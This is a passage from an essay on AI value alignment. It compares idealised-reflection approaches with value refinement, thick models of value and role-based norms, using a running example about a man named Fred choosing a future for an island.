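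How much one self loses by tolerating another's choice depends on how far apart their values are. The scholar would hardly mind losing to the sailor if he scored the wild island at 8.9, but in the example his score falls from 9 to 2. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that small differences between theories can lose most of the possible value, the gap could be even larger when the selves are choosing a future for humanity. Tolerance is therefore a good attitude to vague boundaries between similar outcomes, but it is less satisfying when each of Fred's selves would regard the others' choices as a disaster.

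### Values that someone has to choose

Carlsmith doesn't think tolerance is the whole answer, because some values may not exist until the person chooses them. He illustrates this with the rule "do whatever you would do if you had full information". Suppose Fred gets full information and asks what he should do. The rule now tells him to do whatever he would do, but he would try to do what he should. He can repeat this reasoning forever unless at some point he makes a choice that isn't an attempt to match what another version of himself would choose.

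On this view, Fred's endpoint selves are advisers, and he can reject their advice even if they all agree. Carlsmith describes a friend who was distressed that his idealised self might be a villain like Voldemort. Carlsmith replies that the friend wouldn't have to accept that self's values, and could treat his becoming such a person under certain conditions as one more fact to respond to.

Carlsmith calls these choices "infallible" in a sense, because there is no further standard they could fail to meet. One reader thought this was the wrong word, just as it would be wrong to call someone's taste in food infallible. Carlsmith also thinks such choices differ from picking between two identical tins, because the person isn't indifferent between the options, but he says he has no worked-out account of the difference. Parity could explain part of it. If the university and the wild island are on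 a par, Fred can care a great deal about both and still have no decisive reason to choose either until he commits himself.

An AI can work out what each option would be like for him, rule out the ones that all his selves reject, and tell him why the selves disagree about the rest. But if his values come partly from his own choice, an AI that acts on a prediction of that choice acts before he has the value, so it would have to ask him. How it asks could influence his answer, as with any constructed preference, and he can't personally decide everything a powerful AI might do on his behalf.

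### Betting on convergence

Someone who doesn't know whether reflection converges might still think it rational to act as if it does. If all good ways of reflecting lead to the same values, a person who keeps their present views loses a great deal. If they lead to different values, no outcome is more correct than any other, so the person loses nothing by following one of them. Lukas Gloor, who writes about moral anti-realism, argues that this reasoning works only for people whose values are still underdefined.

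Let $p$ be the chance that Fred's reflection converges, $G$ what he would gain by following it if it does, and $L$ what he would lose by following it if it doesn't. He should bet on convergence if

$$p\,G > (1 - p)\,L$$

The argument for betting assumes that $L$ is zero. That may be true if Fred has no idea what to do with the island. But suppose he has cared all his life about keeping it wild. If reflection doesn't converge, he could give up something he thinks worth fighting for and get the scholar's university only because of the order in which he read some books. With $p = 0.3$, $G = 10$ and $L = 5$, betting on convergence has an expected gain of 3 and an expected loss of 3.5, so he shouldn't bet.

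Gloor recommends that people with firm convictions use cautious forms of reflection, which settle their open questions without revisiting those convictions. Someone who is sure they want to help others, but unsure what makes a life go well, could reflect on what makes a life go well without reconsidering whether to help. Carlsmith agrees that confident people have more reason for caution, but adds that very uncertain people might reasonably be cautious too.

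The calculation measures losses by Fred's present convictions, so it protects a slave owner's convictions as readily as a kind person's. It also treats $p$ as known, although there is almost no evidence about how often long reflection converges. Still, it refutes the claim that every rational person should bet on convergence.

### Refining values

Some researchers would rather help people make their values more precise than predict where those values will end up. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that refining one's values before acting is beneficial on average. Suppose Fred wants to build a library and values this at 6, but hasn't thought about where to put it. He expects that one of two sites will turn out to be worth 8 to him and the other 4, but he doesn't know which. He would get 6 on average if he built without thinking, whereas thinking first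 would let him choose the site worth 8.

The proof relies on an assumption about what Fred expects. Let $A$ be the vague plan, $u_1$ and $u_2$ the values he will give to its two versions after thinking, and $q$ the probability he will then give to the first version. His present value for the plan has to equal the average he expects:

$$U_0(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_2\right]$$

As long as he thinks the two versions may differ in value, choosing the better one beats taking the average. But thinking takes time and effort, so London and Mohseni advise people to continue only while the next refinement is worth it, assuming that each refinement adds less than the one before.

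This model doesn't escape the problem of indeterminate values. It starts from an unlimited thinker who already has a value for every possible option, and treats Fred's present values as a coarser version of that thinker's. It therefore assumes there is a definite value for Fred to find at each site. London and Mohseni say their model covers people making their existing commitments more precise, but not experiences that transform what they want. It therefore doesn't cover the novel that turns altruists into egoists.

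Another of their results is more useful to someone with several endpoint selves. They describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange, then discover that they can both get what they want because the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. A single person with conflicting values can sometimes make a similar discovery. If Fred values both honesty and compassion, he might find a way to tell someone the truth that is also the kindest thing he could do, so he doesn't have to decide how much honesty is worth relative to compassion.

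On the island, the AI might find a disused harbour with enough old buildings for the whole university. The scholar and the sailor score this plan at 9, and the villager, who can use the library, scores it at 6. No self likes it less than P, Q or R, and at least one likes it more than each of them, so the AI can choose it without weights or a common scale. This escapes the problem only when such a plan exists. London and Mohseni prove that refinement has some chance of finding one if the person's expectations allow for it, but that chance could be very small.

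### Recording reasons as well as preferences

A list of scores wouldn't help the AI find the harbour, because it leaves out why the scholar wants a university and why the sailor wants a wild coast. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use "thick models of value", which record what people's values are for and how they support each other. For example, a person may value honesty because it makes trust possible, or health because they want to be there for their children. Someone who puts their career before their relationships may be ambitious or giving in to pressure, and their ranking of the two would be the same either way.

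These models could prevent some serious mistakes. An assistant that understood what a user meant by health might help them feel lively and joyful, whereas a cruder one would only try to maximize their lifespan. But Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

The approach still relies on an idealisation. Edelman and colleagues want to distinguish people who have reconsidered what matters from people whose values have drifted under pressure or manipulation. Their test is whether the person would endorse the change on further reflection, so the designers must specify how the person reflects and what to do if different ways of reflecting give different answers. A record of Fred's reasons would help them see how the novel made him an egoist, but they would still have to judge whether it did so legitimately.

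### Roles and norms

An AI can do many jobs without knowing anyone's final values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. An AI that keeps Fred's accounts would follow the standards of a good accountant. It should record the cost of the ham correctly whether or not he would give up ham after a thousand years of thought.

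Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the search for an endpoint more directly. They criticise the idea that a society has a hidden objective that everyone's better self would endorse, citing Yudkowsky's CEV paper when they describe it. They think societies contain disagreements that argument can't remove, and that people live together through norms and other ways of resolving conflict. What counts as appropriate depends on the setting. A joke that suits a comedy club may not suit a classroom, and friends can take turns paying for dinner without a theory of fairness.

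Leibo and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that has to throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Researchers once worried about how to write such common sense into a robot's goals. They point out that a language model can already distinguish these cases and follow an instruction to act as a human cleaner would, so the robot doesn't need to extrapolate anyone's values.

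The theory is about groups, but it suggests a way to treat the different sides of one person. Fred could eat ham at his mother's table and avoid it with his vegetarian friends. If each choice suits its setting, he may have nothing to correct, though someone looking for his true ranking of ham would have to call one of them a mistake. His endpoint selves could also take turns, as friends do with dinner. For example, he could spend his winters studying and his summers at sea.

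This avoids the need for an endpoint, but Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that norms are often arbitrary and can keep bad behaviour in place. In a society that accepts slavery, an AI that did what people considered appropriate would help slave owners. To avoid this, its designers would need a standard for criticising norms, and what people would accept after reflection is an obvious candidate. The standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to negotiate raise a similar question, because the result depends on who takes part and how long they have to think.

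Roles and norms also work best where people have had time to develop them. An AI can learn from existing practice how to keep Fred's accounts, and perhaps how to manage his island. But no society has had to work out what is appropriate when a machine designs its own successor, so an AI doing that has no established role or norms to follow.
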